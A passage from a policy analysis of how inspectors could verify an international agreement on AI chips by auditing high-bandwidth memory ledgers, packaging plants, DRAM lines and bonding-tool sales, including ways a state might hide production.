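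A single illegal shipment of servers can contain many high-bandwidth memory stacks. *Trade security violations hit record high* (이, 2026) reports that a South Korean company exported 816 AI servers without the necessary licenses. If each server had eight accelerators with six stacks apiece, the shipment contained about 39,000 stacks. The reported value, 250 billion won, is more than the customs service's total for all illegal strategic exports in that period, so either one of the figures is wrong or the agency counted the case differently.

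### Secrecy and competition law

Memory makers would object that their books contain some of their most valuable secrets. A competitor that knew SK hynix's shipments to each customer could work out when NVIDIA would launch a product and how much memory the product would need. Prices are even more sensitive, though inspectors could do most of their work without them.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has dealt with similar worries since 1997 because it inspects commercial chemical plants. Under an annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention, its inspectors must request only the minimum information they need and, as far as possible, store it in a form that does not directly identify the plant. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last five years after they leave, and a special commission handles disputes over breaches. When inspectors analyze samples at a plant, they can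 set the software to report only chemicals relevant to the treaty, so they do not learn the plant's other ingredients.

Inspectors could match HBM ledgers in a similar way. The seller and the buyer would each put their serial numbers through a keyed hash, a function that turns a number into a code that outsiders cannot reverse. If both used the same secret key, the same stack would produce the same code in both lists. Inspectors could compare the codes without seeing the serial numbers and ask for the full records only where a code had no match. Without the key, anyone could hash every likely serial number and compare the results, because serial numbers follow patterns. Matching codes would not prove that the stacks existed, so inspectors would still have to open trays.

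An official system for collecting every HBM maker's sales could also raise competition-law problems by helping the companies fix prices. Samsung and Hynix (now SK hynix) both pleaded guilty in 2005 to fixing DRAM prices. Each company would report to the inspectorate and never to its rivals, but even published industry totals could reveal too much. With three sellers, SK hynix could subtract its own shipments from the total and learn what Samsung and Micron had shipped between them. The inspectorate should therefore publish whether the accounts balanced but not the quantities, even though outside researchers would then have no way to check its work.

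### Who has authority over the books

South Korea might see foreign audits as another American demand. US controls on HBM already apply to Korean products because their makers use American technology, and Jo (2026), in *Nvidia scandal raises export risks for Korean chipmakers*, reports that Samsung and SK hynix could face tighter requirements if US authorities look more closely at NVIDIA's sales. Li and colleagues argue that unpredictable American rules strain an ally that also depends on trade with China, and that the United States should design the system with South Korea. In an audit, Korean officials could then collect the declarations and accompany the inspectors, much as national authorities do under nuclear and chemical agreements.

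South Korea already imposes some of the necessary duties. Since September 1, 2026, exporters of strategic items have had to verify the purchaser, the recipient and the end user before applying for a license, according to the law firm Yulchon's summary, *Korea's Revised Export Control Of Strategic Items* (2026). They must suspend a shipment if the deal may no longer match the license, and must consult the government if a customer asks to resell the goods. The rules do not specify how to verify any of this, so the quality of the checks will probably vary by company.

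The United States would have to accept foreign auditors at Micron and at the American companies that buy most HBM. It accepted chemical weapons inspections, but Congress prohibited inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad. The United States might similarly insist that company records stay in the country. Auditors could work with that restriction if they were able to search the records on site and take away the list of mismatches.

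### False end users

A smuggler can buy from a memory maker through a front company that has a real address and paperwork in order. Tom's Hardware reports that the American nonprofit C4ADS found many shell companies among the buyers of restricted NVIDIA chips. Trade records contained clues, including valuable shipments with no stated weight or freight cost and suspiciously round import values. One Hong Kong company traded $8.7 million of chips on one day in March 2025, shortly before new controls. C4ADS found these patterns after the goods had moved, with far less access than an inspectorate would have.

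Qualification should make it harder to invent an HBM customer than a buyer of finished accelerators, since an HBM customer needs a processor design and a packaging plant. But Huawei did something at least as difficult when it obtained Ascend dies from TSMC despite US controls. Patel and colleagues estimate that it got more than 2.9 million, and IFP says it bought dies through shell companies. TSMC supplied the dies even though it had the chip designs, so a memory maker with only a customer's test results could easily make the same mistake.

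An agreement could rely less on customer checks if it allowed memory makers to deliver only to declared packaging plants, no matter who paid for the stacks. A false customer could still place an order, but it would have to get the memory or the finished accelerators out of a plant that inspectors were watching.

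## Inspecting advanced packaging plants

A rule that memory makers may deliver only to declared packaging plants helps only if inspectors can account for everything inside those plants and the inspected state has no hidden ones. The search for hidden plants relies on satellite images, purchase records and intelligence agencies. Harack and colleagues call such methods unilateral because they work without the inspected state's help. Plant visits are cooperative, since the state has to let inspectors in.

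### What outsiders can see

TSMC's Advanced Backend Fab 6, in Zhunan in northern Taiwan, packages and tests chips. Its Fab 18, in Tainan in the south, makes 5-nanometer and 3-nanometer logic wafers. The two are easy to compare because TSMC planned Fab 6 and the first three phases of Fab 18 to process about the same number of wafers a year. The table uses company announcements for Fab 6 (TSMC, 2023) and Fab 18 (TSMC, 2018, 2022). The cost and job figures for Fab 6 are estimates by the head of the county government, which the Taipei Times (2020) reported. TSMC declined to give a cost.

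| | Advanced Backend Fab 6 (packaging) | Fab 18 (logic) |
|---|---|---|
| Site | 14.3 hectares | 42 hectares for three phases |
| Cleanroom | Larger than TSMC's other packaging plants combined | Over 160,000 m² for three phases; 464,000 m² for eight |
| Yearly capacity | Over 1 million wafer equivalents | Over 1 million wafers from three phases |
| Construction | 2020 to June 2023 | January 2018 to early 2020 (first phase, as planned) |
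| Investment | NT$303 billion | Over NT$500 billion for three phases; over NT$1.86 trillion for eight |
| Jobs | Over 1,000 | 4,000 for three phases |
| EUV machines | None needed | Essential |

For a similar number of wafers, the packaging plant takes up about a third of the land and may need a quarter of the staff. These differences would not help an analyst who had only a satellite picture of one building. *TSMC aims to complete new Tainan fab in 2028 amid AI-driven expansion* (Chang and Kao, 2026) describes plans for another TSMC plant on 15.46 hectares, almost the same area as Fab 6. The company did not say whether it would use its 2-nanometer process there. Construction time would not help either, since Fab 6 took longer to open than the first phase of Fab 18.

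Investment separates packaging plants from chip fabs more clearly, but Fab 6 does not fit the pattern. The county's figure for it, NT$303 billion, is higher than the average for a phase of Fab 18, about NT$230 billion. Later packaging plants look much cheaper. TSMC planned to spend NT$90 billion on one at Tongluo, according to the Taipei Times (2023), and TrendForce's *TSMC Boosts Investment in Advanced Packaging with NTD 500 Billion Plan* (2024) relays a report of six plants in Chiayi for just over NT$500 billion, or about NT$83 billion each. Either Fab 6 was exceptional or the county head's figure included more than the plant.

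Electricity use is probably the best outside sign of a leading-edge logic fab. Taiwan News reports estimates that TSMC's third fab in Kaohsiung would draw 210 megawatts at peak and use 1.8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so it would run at nearly full power day and night. A city councillor quoted in Wccftech's *TSMC's Second 2nm Plant Sparks Environmental Concerns For Water & Power Usage* put the 3-nanometer plant's electricity use at 7 billion kilowatt-hours a year, an average of about 800 megawatts, and a 2-nanometer plant's water use at 100,000 cubic meters a day. NOWnews reported that when officials reviewed the 3-nanometer fab in December 2018, Taiwan's energy bureau, water agency and state power company all had to guarantee supplies. The power lines and water mains for such a plant are hard to hide.

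Public figures for the electricity and water use of individual packaging plants are scarce. Packaging plants should use far less electricity per wafer than chip fabs, because a packaging wafer needs only a few layers of relatively coarse wiring, while a 3-nanometer wafer needs dozens of finer layers. A large cluster of packaging plants would still be noticeable. The one in Chiayi, for example, is getting its own wastewater works and reservoirs, according to Morningstar's *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan*. A single plant could more easily pass for an ordinary electronics factory.

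Gas emissions could help inspectors check a declared plant. Chip factories etch silicon and clean their machines with fluorinated gases, which are powerful greenhouse gases, so companies already track their emissions. The certification company DNV verified TSMC's 2024 greenhouse gas emissions at 33 facilities, including packaging and testing plants. If a declared packaging plant had the emissions of a logic fab, inspectors would have reason to investigate. Packaging plants also do some etching, but their emissions would probably be too small and too common in the electronics industry to reveal a secret plant.

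Packaging plants and logic fabs both have lithography machines, but only logic fabs need EUV. ASML installs and services every EUV machine and knows where they all are, even though factory roofs hide them from view. Packaging plants can print their wiring with much older machines, which many companies own and resell.

Packaging plants are therefore harder to find from outside than leading-edge logic fabs, and a secret one could be far smaller than Fab 6. At the yields used earlier for a month of production, the 11,400 B300s needed for a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 800 packaging wafers, or about 15 a week for a year. Fab 6's rated capacity is enough to process all 800 in about seven hours, though some of that capacity is for other kinds of packaging. The processors would take only about 700 logic wafers, but a 3-nanometer fab needs almost the same range of machines to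 make 700 wafers as to make far more. A packaging line can be small, and its owner may already have processor dies in stock.

### Packaging in a former display factory

TSMC has shown that a factory built for another purpose can be converted to advanced packaging. In August 2024 it agreed to buy a factory in Tainan where Innolux had made liquid-crystal displays. The building has over 96,000 square meters of space and cost NT$17.14 billion, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Acquires Innolux's Plant in Southern Taiwan to Expand Advanced Packaging Capacity* (2024). TweakTown's *TSMC to begin equipment move-in at its biggest CoWoS packaging plant* describes a three-story building that a contractor was hired to strip out. TSMC opened it as a packaging plant, AP8, on April 2, 2025, according to TVBS News' *Taiwan chip giant expands CoWoS capacity with AP8 facility* (2025). Production was due in the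 second half of 2025, according to TrendForce's *TSMC's Newly Acquired AP8 Facility in Southern Taiwan Rumored to Start Production* (2024), so the conversion was expected to take about a year.

People who followed the sale could not tell what the building was for. TSMC told the stock exchange only that it would use the plant for its operations, and a press report copied to SemiWiki noted that the company had not said whether it planned CoWoS or another form of packaging. Micron then reportedly sought two closed AUO display factories in Tainan for packaging and HBM production. According to the Taipei Times, AUO sold Micron one that had made color filters for screens.

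A display factory is easier to convert into a packaging plant than most buildings, because it already has cleanrooms, strong floors and a large power supply. A party could not simply put bonding machines in a warehouse. But from the street or from orbit, a converted display factory looks like any other large industrial building, and a line making 15 wafers a week would fill only a small part of one. An agreement could require parties to declare closed display plants and other buildings with large cleanrooms, and let inspectors visit them. This would not reveal a cleanroom that a party built secretly inside an ordinary factory.

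### What inspectors would count

Declared packaging plants are easier to inspect than declared logic fabs. In a fab, wafers move between hundreds of steps in sealed carriers, and AI processors are hard to tell from phone chips. At a packaging plant, parts arrive in countable units, and inspectors can recognize an accelerator as soon as machines have placed memory stacks beside its processor.

The table uses the earlier example of a plant that starts 125,000 B300 packages in a month and finishes 112,500. The last column gives what the plant would need to finish 1,000 more packages at the same yield.

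| Item | Who supplies it | Honest month | For 1,000 more B300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM stacks | Memory makers | 1,000,000 | 8,889 |
| Processor dies | Logic fab | 250,000 | 2,222 |
| Interposer wafers | TSMC or another foundry | About 7,800 | About 70 |
| Substrates | Substrate makers | 125,000 | 1,111 |
| Failed packages | – | 12,500 | 111 |

Suppose the operator secretly builds those 1,000 accelerators and leaves them out of its books. The suppliers of stacks, dies, interposers and substrates each declare what they ship, so all of them would have to omit the right amount in the right month. If the memory maker omitted 8,889 stacks but the logic fab omitted only 2,000 dies, the fab's declaration would include 222 dies that the plant never recorded. Each supplier would also have to keep its books consistent with its own purchases and scrap. Coordinating this is possible if one government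 controls all the companies, but very hard if they are in South Korea, Taiwan, Japan and the United States.

This check is weaker when TSMC makes the processor dies and interposers and also packages them, because one company then keeps three of the records. Only the memory and substrates come from other companies.

Supplier records also would not reveal working accelerators falsely reported as scrap. The operator could record every part correctly, finish 112,500 accelerators, and report 111,500 finished and 13,500 failed. The reported packaging yield would be 89.2 percent instead of 90, and every supplier's figures would still match. Inspectors would have to see the failed packages. These are much easier to count than scrapped DRAM dies, because there are thousands instead of millions and each is wider than a matchbox. Teradyne, an American maker of chip testers, notes that plants already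 use X-rays to look for defects during assembly. Inspectors could use the same machines to check that a reported failure contains two processor dies and eight stacks. If 1,000 of the 13,500 were empty dummies, checking 30 at random would give a 90 percent chance of finding at least one. As with scrapped dies, the plant would then have to destroy the failures.

Modern plants also record a great deal automatically. At Fab 6, more than 32 kilometers of automated transport move material, and TSMC says it keeps a complete production history for each die. An inspector could pick a finished accelerator, use such a history to look up which stacks and dies should be in it, and ask the memory maker whether it shipped those stacks. The operator runs the database and could edit it, but would have to invent a plausible history for each missing die and make it match the records of the machines, the suppliers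 and the testers.

### Tester hours as a second count

An accelerator is expensive and has many parts that can fail, so the plant and its partners test it repeatedly. Teradyne lists tests of the wafer, the single die, the processor and memory once they are mounted on the interposer wafer, the same module after it is cut from the wafer, and the finished package. Data Center Dynamics reports that Blackwell packages go through their last tests at King Yuan Electronics (KYEC), a Taiwanese testing company. KYEC runs a final test, then burn-in, which uses heat and electrical stress to expose early failures, then a second final test and a system-level test under conditions close to normal use.

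All of this takes up machine time that inspectors can measure. The total sets a ceiling on output:

Packages tested = tester hours used ÷ tester hours per package

Testing time per package has risen steeply. Blackwell takes three to four times as long to test as Hopper, according to Tom's Hardware, which attributes the figure to Doug Lefever, chief executive of the tester maker Advantest. Lefever told the Financial Times that each unit is tested dozens of times on different tools. His company profits from long tests, but it also knows how long they take. Tom's Hardware reports that Rubin takes up to seven times as long, but doesn't make it entirely clear whether the baseline is Hopper or Blackwell. If it is Blackwell, Rubin could take 21 to 28 times as long as Hopper.

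If, for illustration, a Hopper takes one tester hour in all, the 1,111 packages needed for 1,000 undeclared Hoppers would occupy one or two testers for a month. The same number of Blackwells would occupy about five or six, and Rubins about 11, even on the lower reading. An operator can perhaps find time on one machine unnoticed, but 11 machines running around the clock are harder to explain, especially when the industry is short of testers.

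Inspectors would have to time a sample of packages themselves, because the multiple reported in the press is too imprecise for converting tester hours into a package count. If the plant logged 437,500 tester hours in a month, a test time of three hours would imply about 146,000 Blackwells and a test time of four hours about 109,000, a far larger difference than any diversion they hoped to detect. They would have to repeat the timing whenever the engineers changed the test program, and record how many packages each machine tests at once and how many are retested. With those figures, they could use tester hours to check the other counts.

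An undeclared plant needs fewer testers. Its customers will not return faulty goods, so its operator could skip burn-in, run a short electrical test and find the remaining faults by installing the accelerators in servers. More accelerators would fail in use, but a state in a hurry might accept that. Tester hours are therefore good evidence about declared plants but weak evidence that no undeclared plant exists.

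### More companies and more sites

TSMC is building more packaging plants of its own. It had five in Taiwan in 2023, according to the Taipei Times. It has since added AP8 and two plants at Chiayi, where officials broke ground for a second phase in July 2026. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC to build 3 more advanced packaging fabs in Chiayi Science Park* (2026) reports three more plants in that phase, while Morningstar reports two. If TSMC finishes them all and closes none, it will have ten or eleven in Taiwan.

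Those plants are easy to find because TSMC builds them openly. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that a committee discussed the second phase's water use, air pollution and traffic at an environmental review before construction began. The published production dates are less reliable. In 2024 the county expected the first two Chiayi plants to begin mass production by 2028, according to the Taipei Times (2024). TrendForce reported that TSMC then brought forward the installation of equipment, and the first plant was already in mass production by the time of the Chiayi announcement. An inspectorate that planned its first visit around the original date could have missed well over a year of output. Four or five plants on one campus are easier to inspect than the same number in different cities, since one resident team could cover them all.

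Splitting the work among companies also adds sites. Fab 6 can do most of the packaging and testing at one site. Alternatively, GlobalFoundries could make an accelerator's interposer in the United States, a TSMC plant could mount the processor and memory on it, an OSAT could attach the substrate, and KYEC could do the testing. A party could then divert goods at any of the four sites or during the three shipments between them. TrendForce reports that Amkor is also building a packaging and testing plant near TSMC's fabs in Arizona, with production due in 2028.

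The inspectorate would need more people as packaging work spreads across companies, but its accounts would become harder to falsify, because every handover creates two records of the same goods. When TSMC packages its processors on interposers it made itself, nobody outside the company has counted either. If GlobalFoundries supplies the interposers, it knows how many it shipped, and it has a good idea what they are for because the wiring has to fit a particular set of dies. Its count would reveal an undeclared batch that TSMC's books might not. This holds only while the companies are independent and all of them have to make declarations, so an OSAT outside the agreement would leave a gap.

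The list of items to count also has to keep up with packaging technology. Intel's EMIB packages have no large interposer, so an inspector who counted only interposers would miss them. It would be better for the agreement to have inspectors count places for mounting an accelerator, whatever the material underneath.

Panel-level packaging raises the same issue. The plant mounts dies on a rectangular panel instead of a round wafer, which wastes less space at the edges. Teradyne gives a panel size of about 310 by 310 millimeters, which is 36 percent more area than a 300-millimeter wafer, but the gain in packages can be larger. A panel fits 25 interposers the size of a B300's, compared with 16 on a wafer. For modules 100 millimeters on a side, a panel fits nine and a wafer fits four. Inspectors who counted each panel as one wafer would underestimate capacity by more than a third for the B300 and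 by more than half for the larger module.

Packaging on panels may also bring in new kinds of factory, such as display plants. Display makers already move large sheets of glass through cleanrooms, and Teradyne lists glass as a possible interposer material. These companies would have to learn to attach dies far more precisely, but they have the buildings and some of the handling equipment. If an agreement covered only wafer-based plants, its inspections could miss a converted display line.

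### Easy to monitor and easy to copy

Arguments that packaging is easy to monitor are usually part of a claim about the whole supply chain. Scher and colleagues, for example, think the chain would be fairly easy to monitor and hard to copy in secret. Declared packaging plants do seem fairly easy to monitor, because inspectors can count the parts, independent companies supply many of them, and testers provide another check.

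The second half is doubtful for packaging. A packaging plant seems easier to copy than a leading-edge fab, because a converted display factory can be ready in about a year, the work needs no EUV, and Intel and the OSATs are already entering the business. Some skills remain scarce. TrendForce reports an industry view that OSATs cannot easily replicate SoIC, TSMC's method for stacking processor dies vertically, which AMD combines with CoWoS. But a secret plant could do without SoIC and place processor and memory side by side, as Blackwell does.

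Koopmanschap and Barten observe that no rival matches CoWoS in scale or yield, but this matters less for a secret plant than for a commercial buyer. A secret plant does not need the scale, and a state can accept the parts wasted by a poor yield. The main loss would be memory. At a packaging yield of 90 percent, 11,400 finished B300s use up about 101,000 HBM stacks, compared with 182,000 at 50 percent. An unskilled packager would therefore have to divert 80 percent more HBM to make the same number of accelerators, which would give inspectors at the memory plants a better chance of noticing.

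## Detecting the conversion of ordinary DRAM lines to HBM

Counting stacks at HBM plants would not stop a party from making more HBM in a fab declared as making only ordinary DRAM. In March 2024, TrendForce expected memory makers to devote about 250,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of that year, or 14 percent of all DRAM capacity, according to TechPowerUp. That would have left about 1.5 million wafers a month on lines that inspectors concerned only with HBM would not visit.

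### Shared steps and added steps

HBM and ordinary DRAM store data in the same kind of cell, so an ordinary DRAM fab already has the lithography, etching and deposition machines to make the memory part of an HBM die. The fab doesn't have to be new. Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule* notes that leading makers often used established processes for HBM2E and HBM3.

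News reports of a "line conversion" usually describe a change of manufacturing process, not a switch from ordinary DRAM to HBM. Samsung is converting lines at its Pyeongtaek campus to 1c, its newest DRAM process, and wants capacity for more than 200,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to a press report on SemiWiki (2026). Samsung uses 1c for both HBM4 and advanced ordinary DRAM, so the conversion does not show which of them a line will make.

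HBM adds six steps to the ordinary process:

| Added step | Where it happens | What inspectors could see |
|---|---|---|
| New die design | Memory fab | New masks; larger dies, so fewer per wafer |
| TSV formation | Memory fab, or a neighboring one | Deep-etching and copper-plating tools; vias in the wafer |
| Bumping | Packaging line, on the same site or elsewhere | Plating tools; rows of microbumps |
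| Thinning | Packaging line, on the same site or elsewhere | Grinders; very thin wafers on temporary supports |
| Stacking | Usually a separate building | Bonders; finished stacks |
| Stack testing | Usually with the stacking | Testers and their logs |

Forming the vias is the last of these steps that clearly belongs in a fab. SK hynix forms them before it adds the metal wiring, ServeTheHome reports, so a party could not easily buy finished DDR5 wafers and add the vias elsewhere. SK hynix built its M15X fab for HBM next to M15, where it was already expanding its TSV capacity, according to a company announcement on TechPowerUp. Inspectors might therefore find the DRAM lines in one building and the via tools in the next. The top die in each stack needs no vias, according to SemiAnalysis. If the manufacturer leaves them out, inspectors would count only 11 dies with vias for each 12-high stack.

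Later steps in HBM production can take place far from the DRAM fab. Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) describe an HBM packaging plant in Singapore that should contribute meaningfully to supply in 2027. Wafers sent there from Micron's DRAM fabs in Taiwan or Japan would leave a customs record, but a party that kept all the steps in one country would create no such record.

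### How the large makers moved capacity to HBM

Public figures for HBM capacity come from analysts and unnamed industry sources. The table's 2024 row comes from a TrendForce forecast in Asia Business Daily's *Lack of Essential TSV Process Experience for 5th Gen HBM Production*. The 2025 figure for Samsung follows from TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Plans 50% HBM Capacity Surge in 2026, Spotlight on HBM4* (2025), and the 2025 figure for SK hynix is from TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2025). The remaining figures are from TrendForce's *Micron Reportedly to Add 60K HBM Wafers/M, Reaching 100K by Year-End* (2026).

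| HBM wafers a month | Samsung | SK hynix | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 130,000 | 120,000–125,000 | 20,000 |
| 2025 | About 170,000 | 150,000 | 40,000–50,000 |
| 2026 | 150,000–200,000 | 150,000–200,000 | About 100,000 by the end of the year |

The three companies' combined capacity grew from about 270,000 wafers a month to somewhere between 400,000 and 500,000 in two years. Samsung's figures are hard to reconcile. The 2025 analysis that gives SK hynix 150,000 wafers also ranks it first, which would be impossible if Samsung had 170,000. Samsung reportedly planned to reach 250,000 by the end of 2026, yet in September it was processing only about 150,000. Some of the difference may arise because some figures measure installed capacity and others measure actual use. Forecasts have been even less accurate. In 2024, TrendForce relayed a forecast by Taiwan's Commercial Times of 540,000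 wafers a month worldwide by the end of 2025, nearly 50% more than the total in the table.

Micron's record gives the best idea of how long a conversion takes. Although Micron was already one of the world's three largest DRAM makers, its HBM capacity in 2024 was about half of what the industry had expected, which Asia Business Daily blamed on a lack of experience with TSVs. Micron then roughly doubled its capacity in 2025 and should double it again in 2026. Even experienced makers needed at least two quarters to reach stable yields on HBM3 and on 8-high HBM3E, according to TrendForce's *HBM3e 12-Hi Faces Yield Learning Curve and Customer Validation Challenges* (2024).

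Each batch of HBM also takes a long time to make. TechPowerUp (2024) reports TrendForce's estimate that HBM takes more than two quarters from wafer start to final packaging, 1.5 to 2 months longer than DDR5. Inspectors who found a converted line soon after its first wafers would have about half a year before it produced stacks. They would not have that time if the party had already diverted finished stacks.

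### Ordinary memory given up for HBM

Micron calls the amount of ordinary memory lost for each bit of HBM the "trade ratio", and in December 2025 put it at three to one against DDR5. In May 2026 Manish Bhatia, who runs Micron's global operations, said HBM needed more than three times the wafer capacity per bit (Otto, *Micron*, 2026). In August Micron's HBM designer Raghu Sreeramaneni gave the latest figure, roughly three, based on a comparison of HBM3E with DDR5, and said the ratio was rising with each generation (Tom's Hardware, *Hot Chips 2026*, 2026). Micron gave no separate number for HBM4, but the ratio should be above three because HBM4's extra data lines enlarge the die (TrendForce, *HBM4 Raises the Bar on Manufacturing Complexity, Premium Expected to Exceed 30%*, 2025).

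Based on the comparison of HBM3E with DDR5 in Applied Materials' *HBM Memory Demands eBeam Metrology*, die size alone accounts for a ratio of only about two. TrendForce estimated in 2024 that HBM yields were 20 to 30 percent lower than DDR5's. If an HBM die takes twice the area and its yield is a quarter lower, the ratio is about 2.7.

TrendForce's industry totals give a rough check that does not depend on Micron. Its forecasts imply that HBM accounted for about 5 percent of DRAM bits in 2024 and 14 percent of wafer capacity at the end of that year. An ordinary wafer would then carry about 3.1 times as many bits as an HBM wafer. This ratio is probably a little high because HBM capacity was growing, so its average share for the year was below 14 percent.

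### What share of one fab a party would need

This example assumes a fab that starts 100,000 DRAM wafers a month, with 500 dies on each wafer. That size is plausible, as TweakTown reports about 140,000 and 150,000 wafers a month on two Samsung lines at Pyeongtaek. It also assumes that the party wants 100,000 accelerators a year like the B300, each with eight stacks of 12 DRAM dies. At a packaging yield of 90 percent, the party has to start 111,111 packages, which contain about 10.7 million good DRAM dies. In the table, memory yield covers all losses of DRAM dies before packaging.

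| Memory yield | Packaging yield | HBM wafers a month | Share of the fab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 2,222 | 2.2% |
| 40% | 90% | 4,444 | 4.4% |
| 40% | 50% | 8,000 | 8.0% |
| 20% | 50% | 16,000 | 16.0% |

Even a party that wasted four-fifths of its dies and half its packages would need less than a sixth of the fab. HBM4 dies are larger, with perhaps 425 per wafer, and would raise the first figure to 2.6 percent. Stacks of eight dies would instead lower the first figure to 1.5 percent but leave each accelerator with a third less memory. Samsung and SK hynix reportedly plan to ship more 8-high HBM4 to NVIDIA, so such stacks are more than a stopgap.

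With 11,400 B300s, the party could carry out a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. At the better yields, it would need about 3,040 wafers for those chips, slightly fewer than the fab starts every day.

### What would reveal a converted line

The fab would deliver less ordinary memory than expected from its wafer starts. At a trade ratio of three to one, making the HBM for 100,000 accelerators a year would displace about 8 million gigabytes of DDR5 a month. That is enough for 250,000 desktop memory kits of 32 gigabytes, but only 2.2 percent of the fab's output. If the fab's normal yield were 90 percent, the operator could hide the loss by reporting 88 percent. A party with poor HBM yields would lose 8 percent of output, which would be harder to explain because it would look like a drop in yield from 90 percent to about 83 percent.

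The masks used on a DRAM line can show whether it is making HBM. A lithography machine needs a separate mask for each layer it prints, and an HBM die needs a different set of masks from a DDR5 die. Inspectors could register every set in a fab and compare the machines' logs of mask use with the products the operator declared. Because the operator controls the logs, inspectors would also have to check the wafers.

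Die size is the easiest sign to check on a wafer. A DDR5 die is half the size of an HBM3E die of the same capacity, so a wafer would hold about 1,000 DDR5 dies or 500 HBM3E dies. The grid of dies is visible without a microscope. With a microscope, inspectors could also count the banks, the blocks of memory cells that a chip can operate separately. Tom's Hardware gives 256 banks for an HBM4 die and 32 for a DDR5 die. These features would be very hard to disguise because HBM gets its bandwidth by running many banks at once.

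Inspectors could sample carriers of wafers instead of looking at every wafer. A fab that starts 100,000 wafers a month fills about 4,000 carriers of 25 wafers each, and 2,222 HBM wafers would fill 89 of them. Opening 103 carriers at random would give inspectors a 90 percent chance of finding at least one that contains HBM wafers, according to the IAEA's sampling formula.

Monthly sampling can also detect a slow conversion, which a material balance could easily miss. A party that spread its 3,040 wafers evenly over a year would fill about ten carriers a month. If inspectors opened 100 carriers each month, they would have a 22 percent chance of finding at least one of these in a given month, but a 95 percent chance over the year. As with trays of stacks, inspectors would have to pick some carriers from the floor themselves, because the fab's transport system would normally bring them only the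 carriers on the operator's list.

Added tools are a weaker sign of conversion in a busy fab. Deep-etching and copper-plating machines for vias would stand out on a line that declares only DDR5, but measuring tools might not. Applied Materials explains that large HBM dies leave less space between them for test marks, so fabs use electron beams to measure the dies themselves, but memory makers also do this for advanced ordinary DRAM. New tools are also arriving for legitimate reasons. According to moomoo's *Micron Q3 FY2026 Earnings Conference Call*, the industry is converting cleanroom space from NAND, the memory used for storage, to DRAM.

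If HBM wafers spend 1.5 to 2 months longer in production than DDR5 wafers, a line starting 2,222 wafers a month would also have 3,300 to 4,400 extra wafers in progress at any time. Inspectors could find these in a stock count unless the party had moved them to another building for thinning and stacking.

### Shortages and prices

A conversion on this scale would not affect the market. TrendForce relayed a press estimate that 900,000 wafers a month would be nearly 40 percent of world DRAM output in 2025, which implies a total of roughly 2.3 million a month. The 2,222 wafers in the example are about 0.1 percent of that. Meanwhile, the quarterly increases reported by Tom's Hardware imply that DRAM contract prices more than tripled in the first three quarters of 2026.

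The open conversions since 2024 moved between 5 and 10 percent of world DRAM capacity to HBM, and AI Frontiers attributes most of the rise in memory prices in late 2025 to such shifts. But AI companies were also buying more ordinary server memory over the same period, so the price does not show how much capacity had moved.

Honest companies can also show the drop in ordinary DRAM shipments that inspectors would look for. Micron's consumer business was its only unit to ship less memory in its latest quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*. An inspector who saw only those shipments might suspect a secret HBM line, but Micron may have sent the memory to higher-priority customers. Makers may also soon have good reason to convert HBM lines back to ordinary DRAM, because analysts expect DDR5 to earn more per wafer than HBM3E by the end of 2026.

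Market data could be more useful after an agreement capped HBM. If the cap halved HBM production from 450,000 wafers a month, the freed 225,000 could go to ordinary DRAM and increase its wafer supply by about 12 percent. If that increase never came, inspectors should ask where the capacity went. There might be an innocent explanation, since the three companies with most of the market could leave lines idle to keep prices up. Inspectors could easily confirm that a line is idle by visiting it.

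### Every DRAM fab or only the stacking lines

Monitoring only stacking lines would take far fewer inspectors, because all HBM has to pass through a stacking line and few plants other than the HBM makers' own have any reason to stack memory this way. But inspectors can visit only the lines they know about. In the example, a secret line would have to place about 29,000 dies a day, and it could be in a different city from the fab. The fab would send it about three carriers of wafers a day, which would look like an ordinary delivery to a packaging plant.

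Monitoring every DRAM fab would close this gap, but world output would fill about 23 fabs making 100,000 wafers a month each. Permanent teams at all of them would be expensive. Monthly sampling would be much cheaper and would reveal fewer secrets than a full material balance. Inspectors would need to see the size of the dies and whether they contain vias, but not the yield or cell design. Vias alone would not prove a violation, because some high-capacity server modules also use stacked DRAM, but HBM dies have many more vias, to carry 1,024 or 2,048 data lines per stack.

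The best arrangement is probably to keep full wafer accounts at every plant that forms vias or stacks memory, and to sample randomly at the other DRAM fabs. Sampling works only where any HBM wafer is a violation. SK hynix devoted about 30 percent of its DRAM capacity to HBM in 2025, and press reports relayed by TrendForce put the share at nearly 40 percent by 2027. In a fab that is allowed to make HBM, finding an HBM wafer would not show a violation, so inspectors would have to count the wafers started with each set of masks and follow the HBM wafers to the stacking line.

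## Tracking bonders and other stacking and packaging tools

A hidden stacking or packaging line would need machines, some of which are made by only a few companies. If those companies reported every machine they sold, moved or serviced, an inspectorate could keep a register and calculate how much memory any missing machines could stack.

The ideal tool to register would have few makers, have little use outside HBM and accelerators, and work slowly enough that a secret plant would need many units. No tool meets all three conditions.

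### The tools and their makers

Few companies make thermocompression (TC) bonders, which stack DRAM dies using heat and pressure and are fairly specific to HBM. South Korea's Hanmi Semiconductor accounted for 71.2 percent of HBM bonder revenue in the first three quarters of 2025, according to TechInsights figures that Hanmi publicized and Asia Business Daily reported. SEMES had 13.1 percent, and ASMPT and Yamaha Robotics had 5.6 percent each.

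Hanmi's lead looks less secure at SK hynix, its best-known customer. Hanmi was SK hynix's only supplier of HBM bonders until late 2024. A year later, SK hynix was using about 50 bonders for HBM4, roughly half of them from Singapore-based ASMPT, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Places HBM4 TC Bonder Order With ASMPT* (2025). Another Korean company, Hanwha Semitech, joined the supply chain in 2025. None of its machines was in use for HBM4 that December, but TC bonders returned it to profit in the second quarter of 2026, according to Fan's *Hanwha Semitech expands packaging tools as TCB turns profitable* (2026). Samsung has bought from Toray, Shinkawa (a Yamaha Robotics brand) and SEMES, according to TrendForce. An inspectorate would therefore need reports from at least six companies in three countries. SEMES is a Samsung subsidiary, so its records would not be an independent check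 on Samsung.

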